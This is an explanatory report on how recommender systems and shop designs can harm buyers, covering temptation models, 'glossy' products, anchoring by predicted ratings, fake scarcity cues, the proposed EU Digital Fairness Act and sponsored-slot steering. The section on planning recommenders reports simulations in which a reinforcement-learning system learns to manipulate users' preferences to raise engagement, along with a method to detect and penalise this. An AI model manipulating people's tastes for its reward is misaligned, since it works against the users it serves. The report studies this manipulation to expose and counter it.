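If the platform shows only A, and the person has nothing more tempting to do, she takes it and gets 8. If it shows both A and B, she takes B and gets 3, so adding B leaves her 5 worse off. The harm from an extra recommendation has no upper limit here, because she will take even a terrible item if it is tempting enough. In the usual models, people can ignore an extra recommendation, so it can do no harm beyond the trouble of looking at it.

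Ranking items by lasting value alone often fails as a remedy because people have other things to do. One of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. The researcher finally watched the film on a 15-hour flight.

Anwar and colleagues therefore propose ranking each item by what the person would end up with, on average, if it were the only recommendation:

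expected value = chance she takes it × its lasting value + chance she doesn't × average lasting value of what she does instead

Suppose the person's alternative is online gambling, which has a lasting value of 1. On ordinary nights gambling has a choice score of 4.0, and she would choose A over it. On bad nights its score is 5.2, and she would choose only B over it. If half her nights are bad, recommending A gives her a lasting value of 8 half the time and 1 the other half, an average of 4.5. Recommending B gives her 3 every time, so A is the better recommendation. If more than about 70% of her nights are bad, B is better because it keeps her from gambling on those nights.

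Following the rule can also mean sending people away. If a student's alternative is exam revision, and revision is worth more than anything on the platform, the best recommendation is one dull enough for the student to turn down. In a shop, this would mean showing a customer something she will pass over so that she keeps her money, which a shop that earns from sales has little reason to do.

Anwar and colleagues prove that their rule is the best possible if the platform knows every item's lasting value and temptation for each person, how the person weighs them, and how likely each alternative is. A real platform would have to estimate all this. Their method relies on people giving more weight to lasting value when they rate an item afterwards than when they choose it, so that the platform can infer temptation from differences between ratings and choices. The platform would also have to survey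 people about how worthwhile their alternatives are.

In a simulation with 1,000 users, 250 items and 100 outside alternatives, users made 50 choices after a warm-up period and saw 15 recommendations each time. The rule gave users more lasting value than ranking by lasting value alone, or by temptation, ratings or clicks. It still did best when it relied on estimates.

The order of the other methods was less predictable. When the platform's items were more worthwhile but less tempting than the alternatives, ranking by clicks or pure temptation did better than ranking by ratings or lasting value, because it kept people away from something worse. Ordinary recommendations drew people away from better things when the platform's items were less worthwhile than the alternatives. So whether a tempting recommendation harms someone depends on what it replaces, which a shop's logs don't record.

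Anwar and colleagues also used MovieLens, a public collection of 32 million film ratings from about 201,000 people. It has no record of what the site recommended, so they reconstructed plausible recommendations from the dates of the ratings. From these they estimated how tempting each film was, then simulated 50 rounds of choices, in which their rule beat ranking by ratings and by clicks. The rule has not yet been tested on real viewers, and the simulation is weak evidence because the simulated viewers chose exactly as the model assumes and the researchers treated their estimates as exact. Their theorem already implied that the rule would win under those conditions.

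### Products whose faults take time to show

Buyers who aren't tempted can still do badly if they misjudge the product. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2024), in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, model "glossy" products, which for a while seem better than they are. A product might be glossy because an attractive feature distracts from a fault, or because a cost arrives late. They give the example of mobile games that draw people in with polished graphics and easy early wins, then make money from in-game purchases.

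In the model, a product is either good or bad, and a repeat buyer keeps learning about it. Only bad products produce bad news. They all do eventually, but a glossy one doesn't until its gloss wears off. The buyer knows that some bad products are glossy but can't tell which.

For example, a subscription might be worth $100 a month if it is good and nothing if it is bad. Half of all subscriptions are good, and half of the bad ones are glossy. A new subscriber would pay up to $50 a month, and in the model the platform charges exactly what she thinks the product is worth. Each month without bad news makes her more confident, so the price rises. If gloss never wore off, the price would climb towards $67, because she would eventually rule out the bad products without gloss, and two-thirds of the rest are good.

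Now let the platform work out, from the behaviour of similar customers, which products are glossy for her. It can offer her one of two subscriptions that look the same to her:

- The glossy one is certainly bad, but she won't find out while the gloss lasts. Until then she pays $50 a month, rising over time.
- The other one has no gloss, which makes it good with a probability of two in three. If it turns out to be bad, she may discover this at any time and stop paying.

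Suppose a platform can offer a buyer either of two subscriptions, one of which is bad but glossy, meaning that it looks better than it is. The platform earns more from the glossy one if the gloss lasts for years, but more from the other if it lasts for days, because the buyer will soon find out that the glossy one is bad. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that better data about gloss always raises the platform's profit, but helps buyers when gloss is short-lived and harms them when it is long-lived.

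This happens because buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. Those expectations are right on average, so without the data buyers break even. They come out ahead if the platform uses the data to avoid glossy products, since what they get is then better than they expect, and they lose money if it uses the data to pick glossy products, which are worse than they expect. Surplus estimated from their purchases would miss both the gain and the loss.

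Offering more products can increase the harm to buyers. With the odds above, each product has a one in four chance of being glossy, so the platform has a 58% chance of finding at least one glossy product among 3 and a 99% chance among 16. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that adding products harms buyers if gloss lasts long enough, the range is already large enough, and buyers start with similar opinions of all the products. In the matching models, by contrast, a larger range helps buyers by making a good fit easier to find.

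The theorems cover only the two extremes, so they don't establish how many weeks of gloss are too many. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary of the work from the American think tank Brookings, equates short-lived gloss with buyers quickly correcting their mistakes. On that reading, reviews should help a good deal, although buyers in the model learn only from their own purchases. Long-lived gloss seems most plausible for products whose faults nobody notices, such as a food supplement that does nothing.

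The harm also depends on buyers not realising what the platform knows. A buyer who did realise could be wary whenever the platform offered her anything other than the product she already thought best, and the platform couldn't then exploit its data. Acemoglu and colleagues think most people don't understand what platforms can infer about them. They are probably right, and even a suspicious shopper would struggle to tell which of the 16 products in the row is there because it looks better than it is.

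A company could promote glossy products without trying to measure gloss. If it trained a recommender on orders and renewals, glossy products would do well in the data because customers were slow to give up on them. The platform in this model seeks profit, unlike those in the other two models, but a well-meaning company that took renewals as a sign of satisfaction could make the same recommendations.

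### From watching to buying

Two of the three models describe people watching things, and buying differs in important ways, most obviously because it costs money. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a suggested break in a feed as an item with little moreishness, which gives the reflective self a chance to take over. Checking a total and entering a card number probably has a similar effect, so people are less likely to buy a second lamp on impulse than to watch a second video. A saved card and a one-click order button would weaken that protection, as autoplay does for videos.

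When the protection fails, however, a shopper loses more than a viewer who wastes a few minutes on an unwanted video. If W in the formula above is instead the $40 price of a useless product, even a 5% chance of being drawn into another purchase costs the shopper about $2 per visit.

Shoppers seem to guard against temptation when they are spending money. Milkman and colleagues describe a supermarket study in which Klaus Wertenbroch compared 30 "vice" products with 30 matched "virtue" products and found that the vices carried steeper discounts for buying in quantity. One explanation is that people are reluctant to stock up on treats they know they will consume too fast, so shops have to offer bigger discounts to persuade them.

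The choice score carries over to shops fairly well. Anwar and colleagues say that their model suits YouTube or Netflix, where people pick one thing to watch, better than social media feeds, where seeing an item is almost the same as consuming it. Picking one chair from a row is much more like picking a film. In a shop, a purchase is diverted when B crowds out A, and induced when B beats keeping the money. But the score doesn't include price, so it misses that someone who can't resist a $4 chocolate bar may have no trouble resisting a $400 coat, however tempting it is.

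Returns limit the damage if the buyer discovers the problem in time. With a 30-day return period, a buyer who discovers it after ten days can get a refund, and the shop then has a reason to stop recommending the product. If she discovers it after three months, she can no longer return the product.

In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, people leave a platform that does them more harm than good because they know from experience what a visit is like. People make many kinds of purchases only rarely, so they get little of that experience.

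In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a platform has no reason to push glossy products in a one-off sale. Gloss in their model delays the buyer's discovery that a product is bad but doesn't make the product look better at first, so the extra profit comes from later purchases. If the buyer buys only once, two products that she thinks equally good earn the same amount, even if one is glossy. The model therefore fits subscriptions, cosmetics and games better than sofas. A sofa can look better in its photograph than in the living room, and a recommender trained on orders would favour it for that reason, but this simpler mechanism doesn't require predicting how long the buyer will stay fooled.

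### Recommendations and impulse purchases

There is little direct evidence that recommendations lead people to buy on impulse, but online shops use many other methods that could. A study of 200 major retail sites found an average of 19 features per site that can encourage impulse buying, such as discounts (University of Michigan School of Information, *Online retailer tactics and impulse buying*, 2019). The count doesn't show how many purchases these features cause, or how many of those purchases buyers would rather not have made.

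A site's design seems to affect the urge to buy. *The Influence of Website Characteristics on a Consumer's Urge to Buy Impulsively* reports two studies in which many participants felt this urge whatever the quality of the site, but changes in quality affected how likely and how strong it was. Ease of navigation was one of the qualities that mattered. Because easy navigation also saves shoppers time, it is hard to separate good design from temptation.

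*How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers*, an article from Duke's Fuqua business school, quotes Ali Makhdoumi, an economist at the school who helped develop the gloss model, on the mechanisms behind impulse buying: "Platforms can predict these forces and they may use them for gain." The model shows when this would be profitable, but it includes no data on whether platforms do it.

In a field experiment at an online bookseller, Li, Grahl and Hinz (2021, *How Do Recommender Systems Lead to Consumer Purchases?*) found that personalised recommendations raised shoppers' propensity to buy by 12.4% and the value of their baskets by 1.7%. This was mostly because shoppers considered more books, and partly because they looked more closely at each one.

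This could be good or bad for readers. Considering more books can help a reader find one she will love, and giving each book more attention doesn't seem much like impulse buying. But a longer list is more likely to include a B that she buys instead of an A. Li and colleagues measured what people considered and bought, so their results fit either account.

Hostler, Yoon and colleagues (2011) came closer to measuring impulse buying in *Assessing the Impact of Recommendation Agents on On-line Consumer Unplanned Purchase Behavior*. They asked 251 business students to imagine that they had just installed a home cinema and to list the films they planned to buy for it. The students then shopped in a mock online store, which showed some of them, picked at random, recommendations based on their tastes and showed the others films chosen by chance. Any film in the basket that was not on the student's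 list counted as unplanned.

Students with real recommendations ended up with 3.36 unplanned films on average, against 3.12 for the others. The numbers varied so much between students (standard deviation about 3 in both groups) that this gap could easily be chance. Hostler and colleagues nevertheless report a positive effect, which they estimate indirectly. In their statistical model, recommendations made students more satisfied with the site and led them to put more films in their baskets for each one they examined, and both were associated with more unplanned purchases. The model has no direct path from recommendations to unplanned purchases.

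The students also spent no money, which removes the main reason to hold back. And a film can be unplanned without being an impulse the buyer regrets. A student who added a film she hadn't listed would count as an unplanned purchaser whether she had been meaning to watch it for years or chose it because of the poster.

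## Changing what buyers want and what they think a product is worth

What a shop displays can change buyers' tastes and beliefs, whereas a recommender that tempts people or shows them glossy products works on those they already have. A predicted rating beside a song can make the song seem worth more, and a countdown can rush someone into buying a coat she would otherwise have thought over. Months of similar recommendations might even change a buyer's tastes. In each case the shop's logs would show higher demand, whether or not the buyer ended up with anything better.

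### Predicted ratings as anchors

Some recommenders show people a number, such as a prediction that they would rate a film 4.5 out of 5 stars. People who see a number before judging something tend to make a judgement too close to that number, which psychologists call anchoring. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this by spinning a wheel of fortune before asking people to estimate quantities such as the number of African countries in the United Nations. The estimates moved towards the number the wheel landed on.

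Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), tested whether a recommender's predictions change people's opinions of something they have just watched. They showed 206 people the same 24-minute sitcom episode, which none of them had seen, and asked them to rate it from 1 to 5 stars. A control group of 29 saw no prediction. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else a prediction of 1.5 or 4.5 stars and presented it as a recommender's. Some saw it before the episode and others afterwards, just before giving their own rating. The researchers told 60 people that the system was at an early stage of development and its prediction was tentative.

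In a second experiment, the researchers shifted a working recommender's predictions up or down. In a third, people rated jokes shown beside predictions that the researchers had shifted by varying amounts.

The journal version, *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?* (2013), reports that people's ratings moved towards the predicted rating they were shown. The effect was roughly proportional to how far the prediction had been shifted, so small errors in a prediction matter as well as large ones. It also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, which suggests that they treated the prediction as evidence and weren't just repeating a number.

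If a system's predictions are usually right, a viewer who dislikes a show it recommended might reasonably wonder whether she was just in a bad mood. But these predictions contained no information about the episode, and watching it gave viewers much better evidence.

An earlier experiment by Dan Cosley and others, which Adomavicius and colleagues describe, had similar results with films. People who rated the same film twice gave consistent ratings if they saw no prediction the second time. When they saw a prediction one point above or below their original rating, their new rating tended to move towards it. But they had seen the films some time before, so the prediction may have filled gaps in their memory. The sitcom experiment avoids this problem because people rated the episode straight after watching it.

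These ratings don't show whether people enjoyed themselves more or only gave a higher score. A high predicted rating might make a comedy funnier, just as people might enjoy a wine more if they think it is expensive. But if the prediction changes only the viewer's rating, she gains nothing and her next recommendations may be worse.

*Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay*, a later paper by the same team, reports three experiments in which people saw recommendations for digital songs and stated how much they would pay for them. In the first, the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, and these still affected what people would pay after the researchers allowed for their tastes and backgrounds. Songs are well suited to testing for this effect because, as MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Hidden Side Effects of Recommendation Systems* explains, people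 have to spend time on music, books and films before they know whether they like them.

The result on payment is more worrying than the one on ratings. In a hypothetical example, a song costs a dollar and is worth 80 cents to a listener. An extra star raises what she would pay to $1.05, so she buys it. Her decision utility has gone up, but she loses 20 cents unless the star also makes her enjoy the song more.

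#### Ratings that confirm themselves

A recommender learns from the ratings people give, so anchoring can also hide its mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that people move their ratings 30% of the way towards the prediction they see. A customer who would have given a film 3 stars sees a prediction of 4 and rates it 3.3. The system's error now appears to be 0.7 stars instead of 1, and the 3.3 goes into the data for its next predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues list both problems, along with the risk that someone could exploit the effect to push the system's ratings in their favour.

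This bias is hard to remove later. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) concludes that correcting the ratings with an algorithm works poorly, most likely because the bias varies so much between people and items. Changing the display so that it influences people less is more promising. In laboratory experiments, some designs reduced the bias more than others. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) takes the same approach.

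A recommended product can act as an anchor even without a rating, because people use its features as a starting point. Someone who first sees a large, expensive suitcase may choose a bigger one than she would have otherwise. From the anchoring experiments in *New Hidden Persuaders*, Köcher and Holzmüller (2017) conclude that sellers could use recommendations to nudge customers towards particular choices, and they raise the question of consumer protection.

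This is good evidence that displayed predictions can change what people think and what they would pay, but weaker evidence about how much ordinary shops gain from showing them. The sitcom experiment used people from a paid pool who were not shopping, and many shops don't show personal predictions at all. Average ratings from other customers are much more common, and Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues tested those as anchors too in *Understanding effects of personalized vs. aggregate ratings on user preferences*. Average ratings may also influence people's opinions, but they usually reflect real experience with the product, so their influence often makes those opinions more accurate.

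### A reason to buy now

Shops also show messages that make waiting seem risky. A scarcity message gives a low stock figure, a countdown shows when an offer ends, and a popularity message shows how many others are looking at the product or have bought it. Citizens Advice's *Online Choice Architecture and Vulnerability* gives the example of a timer showing 20 seconds left on an offer.

Such messages can raise sales even when shoppers act rationally. Suppose a coat costs $100 and a shopper thinks it is equally likely to be worth $130 or $80 to her, depending on how warm it is. If she buys it now, she gains $5 on average. If she waits a day and reads the reviews, she will learn which it is and buy only if it is worth $130. She gains $15 on average this way, so she decides to wait.

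Now the page shows only two coats left, and she thinks there is an 80% chance they will be gone tomorrow. Waiting is worth only $3 on average, so she buys the coat at once.

| | Average gain if she buys now | Average gain if she waits |
|---|---|---|
| Plenty of coats left | $5 | $15 |
| 80% chance of selling out | $5 | $3 |

If the message is true, she gets $5 instead of $3. If it is false and the shop has a warehouse full of coats, it costs her $10. Half the shoppers in her position pay $100 for a coat worth $80. An A/B test would show the message doubling sales to such shoppers, because only half of them would have bought the coat without it.

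The harm is smaller if a buyer can return a coat for free, but she has no such protection with a hotel booking she can't cancel.

A shopper who is told that 37 people are looking at a coat may infer that it is good, as well as that it may sell out. The message can therefore change what she thinks the coat is worth as well as how long she thinks she can wait. This is useful if the other people know something she doesn't, but much less useful if they are all looking at the coat because a recommender put it at the top of their screens.

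Timers may also work by leaving people too flustered to compare prices. The effect on sales would look the same, so a shop that wanted to know whether it was rushing people into bad purchases could compare returns as well. Say 50 of every 1,000 visitors buy without the timer and 5 of them return their purchase, while 60 buy with the timer and 9 return it. The overall return rate rises only from 10% to 15%, but the timer adds 4 returns for every 10 sales it adds.

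A crossed-out price combines pressure with anchoring. In another example from Citizens Advice, "was £22.99, now £19.99", the higher price suggests what the product is worth and the lower one suggests a bargain that may not last. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the mattress company Simba Sleep over such prices. According to the law firm Ashurst, the CMA considered the company's "was" price potentially misleading because it had sold few mattresses at that price. Ashurst also lists "choice pressure" as a separate kind of practice under consumer law.

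### How often shoppers meet these designs

In November 2026, the UK government published *Online choice architecture mapping*, a study of what people encounter as they shop. Choice architecture is how buttons, prompts, defaults and other parts of a page structure people's choices. Salvador (2026) reports in *UK shopping study finds pressure cues vary across platforms and stages* that the researchers made 630 simulated shopping journeys on seven platforms, following set tasks on websites and apps. On average, each journey contained 15.7 different design features that could shape a buying decision.

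That number includes many features that help shoppers, so it is not a count of tricks. Of the journeys that reached a product page, 96% showed reviews and ratings there, and 81% of all journeys included feedback when the researchers added something to the basket. Good reviews help shoppers judge a product, and a message confirming that it is in the basket stops them from adding it twice. Popularity claims and suggestions for similar products were also nearly universal, and their value depends on whether the claims are true and the suggestions are good.

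The platforms varied widely. Games, such as a wheel to spin for a discount, appeared in none of the recorded journeys on some platforms and in 99% on another. Pop-ups and prompts appeared in anywhere from 0% to 87% of journeys, depending on the platform. Large shops can evidently do business without these features, but seven platforms are too few to establish how common they are across British retail.

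The researchers recorded exposure but did not measure how customers responded or whether anything harmed them. Exposure alone does not establish harm, as an earlier British study of defaults illustrates. *Potentially harmful online choice architecture* (Alma Economics, 2024) covers 558 popular shopping websites and apps. Defaults appeared on 49% of them, and on 69% of those run by retailers. Most of the defaults were preselected options, typically for delivery at the checkout. Alma Economics judged a majority of the defaults not harmful because they did not direct people to more expensive options.

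According to the CMA's 2022 *Evidence review of Online Choice Architecture and consumer and competition harm*, businesses can use online design to match people with suitable products or save them time, but it also gives sellers an advantage over customers who may not realise that anyone is influencing them and measuring what they do. The review cites evidence that businesses put considerable effort into these designs and test different versions on real visitors, so a shop can choose a pressure message the same way it chooses a ranking.

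Outsiders have mostly checked pages by hand, which limits how many they can cover. *ManipulationDetect* (Mills, Mills and Sunstein, 2025) presents an AI tool for auditing these designs. Automation should help more with fake countdowns, which a program can detect by reloading the page to see whether the timer restarts, than with false claims of low stock, which it can't check without knowing what is in the warehouse.

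### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a law on these practices, the Digital Fairness Act, on 11 November 2026. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that it would replace the EU's existing directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation, which applies in all 27 member states without separate national laws. It would also add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations for digital commerce.

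The proposal would ban dark patterns, designs that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. One example, from The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026), is falsely claiming that a product is almost sold out. The article also reports possible fines of up to 6% of global turnover for cross-border abuses. The proposal would also require clearer pricing. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban selling loot boxes (paid random prizes in games) to minors and let people turn off addictive features.

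A draft that leaked shortly before publication contained a list of ten banned designs, as reported in Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026). The Polish article Spider's Web's *Zostały już tylko dwie sztuki?* (2026), whose title means "Only two left?", describes several of them:

- extra products that the shop has already ticked
- prices it deliberately hides
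- false information about how popular an offer is
- pop-ups that repeatedly urge people to change a decision
- messages that make it seem unreasonable to refuse a purchase.

Under that draft, shops could still tell customers when stock really is limited. This fits the coat example, where the shopper benefited from a true message but lost $10 because of a false one. The draft would also allow true but misleading messages, such as a notice that two coats are left when another thousand will arrive in the morning, unless a regulator could show that the notice deceived people or stopped them from making an informed choice.

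In early December 2026, the Act is still a Commission proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text before it can become law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, see significant advances in the proposal but question its scope and coherence. They also leave open whether it would protect people well from AI agents and personalised prices.

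### Recommenders that plan ahead

Ratings and countdowns affect one purchase at a time. A recommender that someone uses for months could also change their tastes, and the objectives of some recommenders would reward this.

The scoring models described earlier predict what a person will do with the item she is shown. Some companies instead train recommenders to maximise engagement over many visits, usually with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which series of actions earns the most reward. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) note a sharp rise in interest in the method, with prominent work at YouTube and Meta. Planning ahead can be good for users, because annoying them now may reduce their engagement later. But since some people are easier to satisfy than others, the system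 may also learn to change users' preferences so that they become easier to satisfy.

One way to make people easier to satisfy is to make them more predictable. Suppose a row contains two items, one worth 1 to a user and the other worth 0. In a standard model of choice, which Carroll and colleagues use, she picks the better one with probability

e^β / (e^β + 1)

where β measures how consistently she chooses what she likes. If β is 1, she picks the better item 73% of the time. If it is 4, she does so 98% of the time. A system that could change her tastes to ones she acts on more consistently would therefore get more engagement from the same row.

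Changing her tastes may mean earning less at first. Suppose the system must show her unfamiliar recommendations for two visits, earning only 0.4 on each, before her tastes change. Over ten visits, it would earn about 7.3 if it left her tastes alone and 8.7 if it changed them. A system that maximises earnings on the next visit alone would leave them alone, because that earns 0.73 rather than 0.4. One that maximises earnings over all ten visits would change them, despite the lower earnings on the first two.

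A recommender system can learn to change what buyers want without being programmed to, because its reward counts engagement after the change in full, even if the buyer would once have disliked what she now chooses.

### Predicting and penalising the change

Carroll and colleagues propose that companies estimate such effects before they switch on a new recommender. Their method has four steps.

1. **Learn how tastes change.** A model studies records of what users saw and what they chose. Because tastes don't appear in the records, the model guesses each user's current tastes, predicts her next choice from them, and adjusts when the prediction is wrong.
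2. **Simulate the new recommender.** The new system picks a row, the model predicts what the user would choose and how her tastes would change, and the process repeats. No real person has to use the system.
3. **Compare the result with a trusted baseline.** One baseline is the tastes the user started with. Another is the tastes she would develop if the system recommended items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call natural preference shifts.
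4. **Retrain with a penalty.** The system's objective now also rewards it for choosing items that the user would have valued under the baseline tastes.

They measure the distance between the predicted tastes and a baseline as

distance = value of the chosen items to the user as she has become − value of the same items to the user as she would have been

If a playlist is worth 8 to a listener now but would have been worth only 2 without the recommender's influence, the distance is 6. If it would have been worth 8 anyway, the distance is zero, however much her tastes have changed. So the measure counts only the changes in taste that affect what she gets out of the recommendations.

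To test the method, Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose tastes they knew exactly. Tastes were points on a circle, measured in degrees, and users began near 130°. Users partly adapted to what they expected to see, so someone who kept getting jazz had a reason to learn to like it. The researchers also made users much more consistent around 270° than elsewhere.

They then trained short-sighted and forward-planning recommenders, with and without the penalty. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

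| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting tastes | Value by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Planning, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner without a penalty produced 31% more engagement than the short-sighted system, so it would win an A/B test. But the choices it led users to make were worth nothing to them by their original tastes, and less than nothing by the tastes they would have developed naturally. The short-sighted system moved users in the same direction, though less far, so a shop can't avoid the problem completely by using a system that doesn't plan ahead.

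The penalty worked well in the planner. Engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, though Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight. Few companies would voluntarily accept such a drop, particularly if their competitors did not.

These figures come from systems that trained directly on the simulated users. A real company couldn't safely experiment on its customers like this, so the researchers also trained systems on a model learned from 7,500 records of past behaviour. The planner with a penalty did almost as well this way, with a total of 15.5 over the three measures, against 16.1 when it trained directly on the users.

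The learned model was less accurate at estimating harm. It made the planner without a penalty look less harmful than it was, predicting a total of 7.2 when the true figure was 3.4, probably because the older recommenders in its data had rarely taken people so far from their original tastes. It still ranked the two planners correctly, which is enough to choose between them. But a company that used it to decide whether one system was safe enough to launch could be badly misled.

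### From the simulation to real shops

This experiment shows that a planning recommender can learn to change people's tastes for its own gain, but not that any shop's recommender does so. Carroll and colleagues built the region of predictable tastes into the simulation, and they acknowledge choosing a setting in which a planner would act on the incentive. Real tastes may have no such region, or people may be too stubborn to move there. The simulated users adapt according to an economic theory, and real people are presumably more complicated. In 2022, the researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of this influence occurs in practice.

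Shops also seem less likely than video sites to change what people want. A person may watch twenty videos in an evening but buy a sofa once in ten years, so a recommender has little chance to experiment with changing her taste in sofas. It could more plausibly change tastes in clothes, cosmetics and food, because people buy them often and their tastes in them do change.

A long experiment could test directly whether recommenders change people's tastes. For a year, a shop would show one group its usual recommendations and another group random or bestselling products. It would then show both groups the same unpersonalised page and compare what they chose. If the usual recommender had changed people's tastes, the groups would choose differently. Wayfair's two-year experiment was long enough and had a bestseller group, but its main results cover what people bought and returned while the groups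 were still seeing different recommendations.

The baseline of random recommendations is not neutral, since it reflects whatever the shop stocks. If nine-tenths of the catalogue is fast fashion, people's natural tastes, by this definition, are the ones they would acquire from looking mostly at fast fashion. A system that stayed too close to a customer's starting tastes would also never introduce her to anything new. Carroll and colleagues say that they don't want to keep people's preferences static, and that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They treat a large distance as a reason to investigate.

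### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, whereas ordinary persuasion gives people something to judge. For example, a shop's notice that only three coats are left is persuasion if it is true, because the number left affects whether a shopper should wait. If the notice is false, it is manipulation, but the shopper reasons in exactly the same way, so we can't tell the two apart by studying her decision and have to check the stock.

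A shop can also manipulate a buyer without harming them. Half the shoppers who hurry to buy because of a false notice get a $130 coat for $100 and are probably delighted with it. The shop has still manipulated them, and hurrying leaves shoppers worse off on average than waiting would have.

A useful test for manipulation is whether the influence would still work if the shopper knew how it worked. A true notice would still matter to her, but a countdown that restarts whenever she reloads the page would not. The test works less well for a pop-up that repeats the same question five times, because she knows exactly what it is doing and may still give in to make it stop. This pressure counts as manipulation only if wearing someone down bypasses her judgement. The leaked draft of the Digital Fairness Act lists such pop-ups alongside false claims, so a court applying it wouldn't have to decide whether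 they are manipulative.

Predicted ratings are harder to classify. An honest prediction is advice, like a bookseller's, and the reader can ignore it. If a shop secretly added half a star to its most profitable products, that would clearly be manipulation. But suppose the model happens to overrate some products, and the shop keeps it because it won an A/B test on sales. Nobody has lied or even noticed the error, yet customers pay too much for the same reason as before. Since the definition doesn't require intent, this seems to be manipulation too, at least once the shop has had a fair chance to check its predictions against what customers think later. (Persuasion by chatbots adds the complication that the advice can answer back.)

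Changing someone's tastes is the hardest case, because every recommendation may be honest and the person may be happy with the result. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, an extended abstract from 2021, gives changing people's preferences to make them more predictable as an example of manipulative behaviour. But a good music teacher also tries to change a pupil's tastes over months, and may well make them more consistent. The pupil knows this is the aim, and the teacher can explain what to listen for, so the pupil can judge whether the music is worth the effort. The planner in the simulation gave users no such reasons, and would have moved their tastes to any other point on the circle if the reward had been the same.

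The distance measure would also flag the teacher, since random recommendations would rarely have led the pupil to late Beethoven. A company can use it to see how far its recommender has shifted people's tastes, but someone still has to decide whether those tastes changed for reasons people could assess, and whether their old tastes or their new ones should count.

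## Steering buyers towards profitable and sponsored products

A platform can earn more from shoppers by choosing which of several decent products they see first, without tempting them or changing what they want. Buyers have trouble noticing this steering because the top product may be fine, even though a better or cheaper one is further down the list, where fewer people look.

### What a prominent slot earns

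Marketplaces usually take a commission when another company's product sells. Many also sell sponsored slots, for which the seller typically pays a fee each time someone clicks. Suppose two kettles both cost $40 and the marketplace takes a 15% commission, or $6. If it shows the first kettle, 5% of shoppers buy it, which earns the marketplace an average of 30 cents per display. If it shows the second, 3% buy it, which earns 18 cents in commission. But the second seller also pays $1.50 per click, and 10% of shoppers click, which adds 15 cents. The second kettle therefore earns the marketplace 33 cents per display, so a marketplace that ranks by earnings lists it first (or, in a chatbot, mentions it first).

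Tempting or pressuring shoppers raises sales, but in this example the marketplace earns more by selling fewer kettles. The number of purchases, though an imperfect guide to what shoppers want, would therefore be a better one than the marketplace's revenue. The second seller also pays $5 in advertising for every kettle sold, and may pass some of that on to buyers through a higher price.

Sponsored slots can still help buyers. The most a seller can afford to pay for a click is the profit on a sale multiplied by the chance that the click leads to one. If 30% of people who click on a kettle buy it and the seller makes $10 on each, a click is worth $3. Sellers of products that people like can therefore outbid sellers of products that people click on but don't buy. But a click is also worth $3 to a seller who makes $30 on each sale and sells to only 10% of those who click, so high margins help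 sellers win slots as much as popularity does.

Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, use a simple formula for how a platform might weigh a buyer's interests against its own or a seller's:

score = value to the buyer − α × price

If α is 1, the score is the buyer's consumer surplus. If α is 0, the platform ignores price and ranks products by how much the buyer would value them. Franck and Peitz, a lawyer and an economist at the University of Mannheim, show that a platform giving equal weight to buyers' and sellers' gains would set α to 0 if all the products cost the same to supply. By the same formula, a platform that gave sellers twice as much weight as buyers would set α to −1, so a higher price would improve a product's rank. Each of these three values of α would put a different lamp first.

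| | Value to the buyer | Price | Score if α = 1 | Score if α = 0 | Score if α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp X | $60 | $40 | **20** | 60 | 100 |
| Lamp Y | $65 | $50 | 15 | **65** | 115 |
| Lamp Z | $62 | $60 | 2 | 62 | **122** |

Someone who buys lamp Z gains $2, so she has no reason to return it or complain. But if she would otherwise have bought X, steering her to Z has cost her $18. Steering can therefore cost buyers a lot even when every purchase is worth making. Recommendations that steer buyers can still match them with better products. The retailer that Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov studied gave some weight to profit and still served buyers better than a bestseller list.

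### A video service with random prices and slots

It is hard to tell from ordinary sales records how prominence affects buyers, because platforms tend to give the best slots to products that would sell well anyway. Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, avoided this problem with the help of a multinational telecommunications company that rents films through its customers' televisions. For half a year, the company randomised the prices and positions of films for more than 600,000 households.

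The films appeared in a row in a new menu called "Good Deals". Films further to the left stand out more in a country where people read from left to right. Each month, the researchers drew 45 films from a pool of 270 bestsellers and showed each household a random 15 of them in random order. Each household was also randomly assigned either the usual rental prices or prices equal to what each film cost the company, which were 25% lower on average.

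People were less sensitive to price when a film was in one of the first two slots, which were the most prominent. In ordinary slots, a 1% higher price reduced rentals by about 0.30% among premium subscribers and 0.76% among standard ones. In the first two slots, the same increase reduced rentals by about 0.23% and 0.69% respectively. Popular, recent and highly rated films accounted for the difference. Putting an obscure film in one of these slots did not make people more willing to pay a high price for it.

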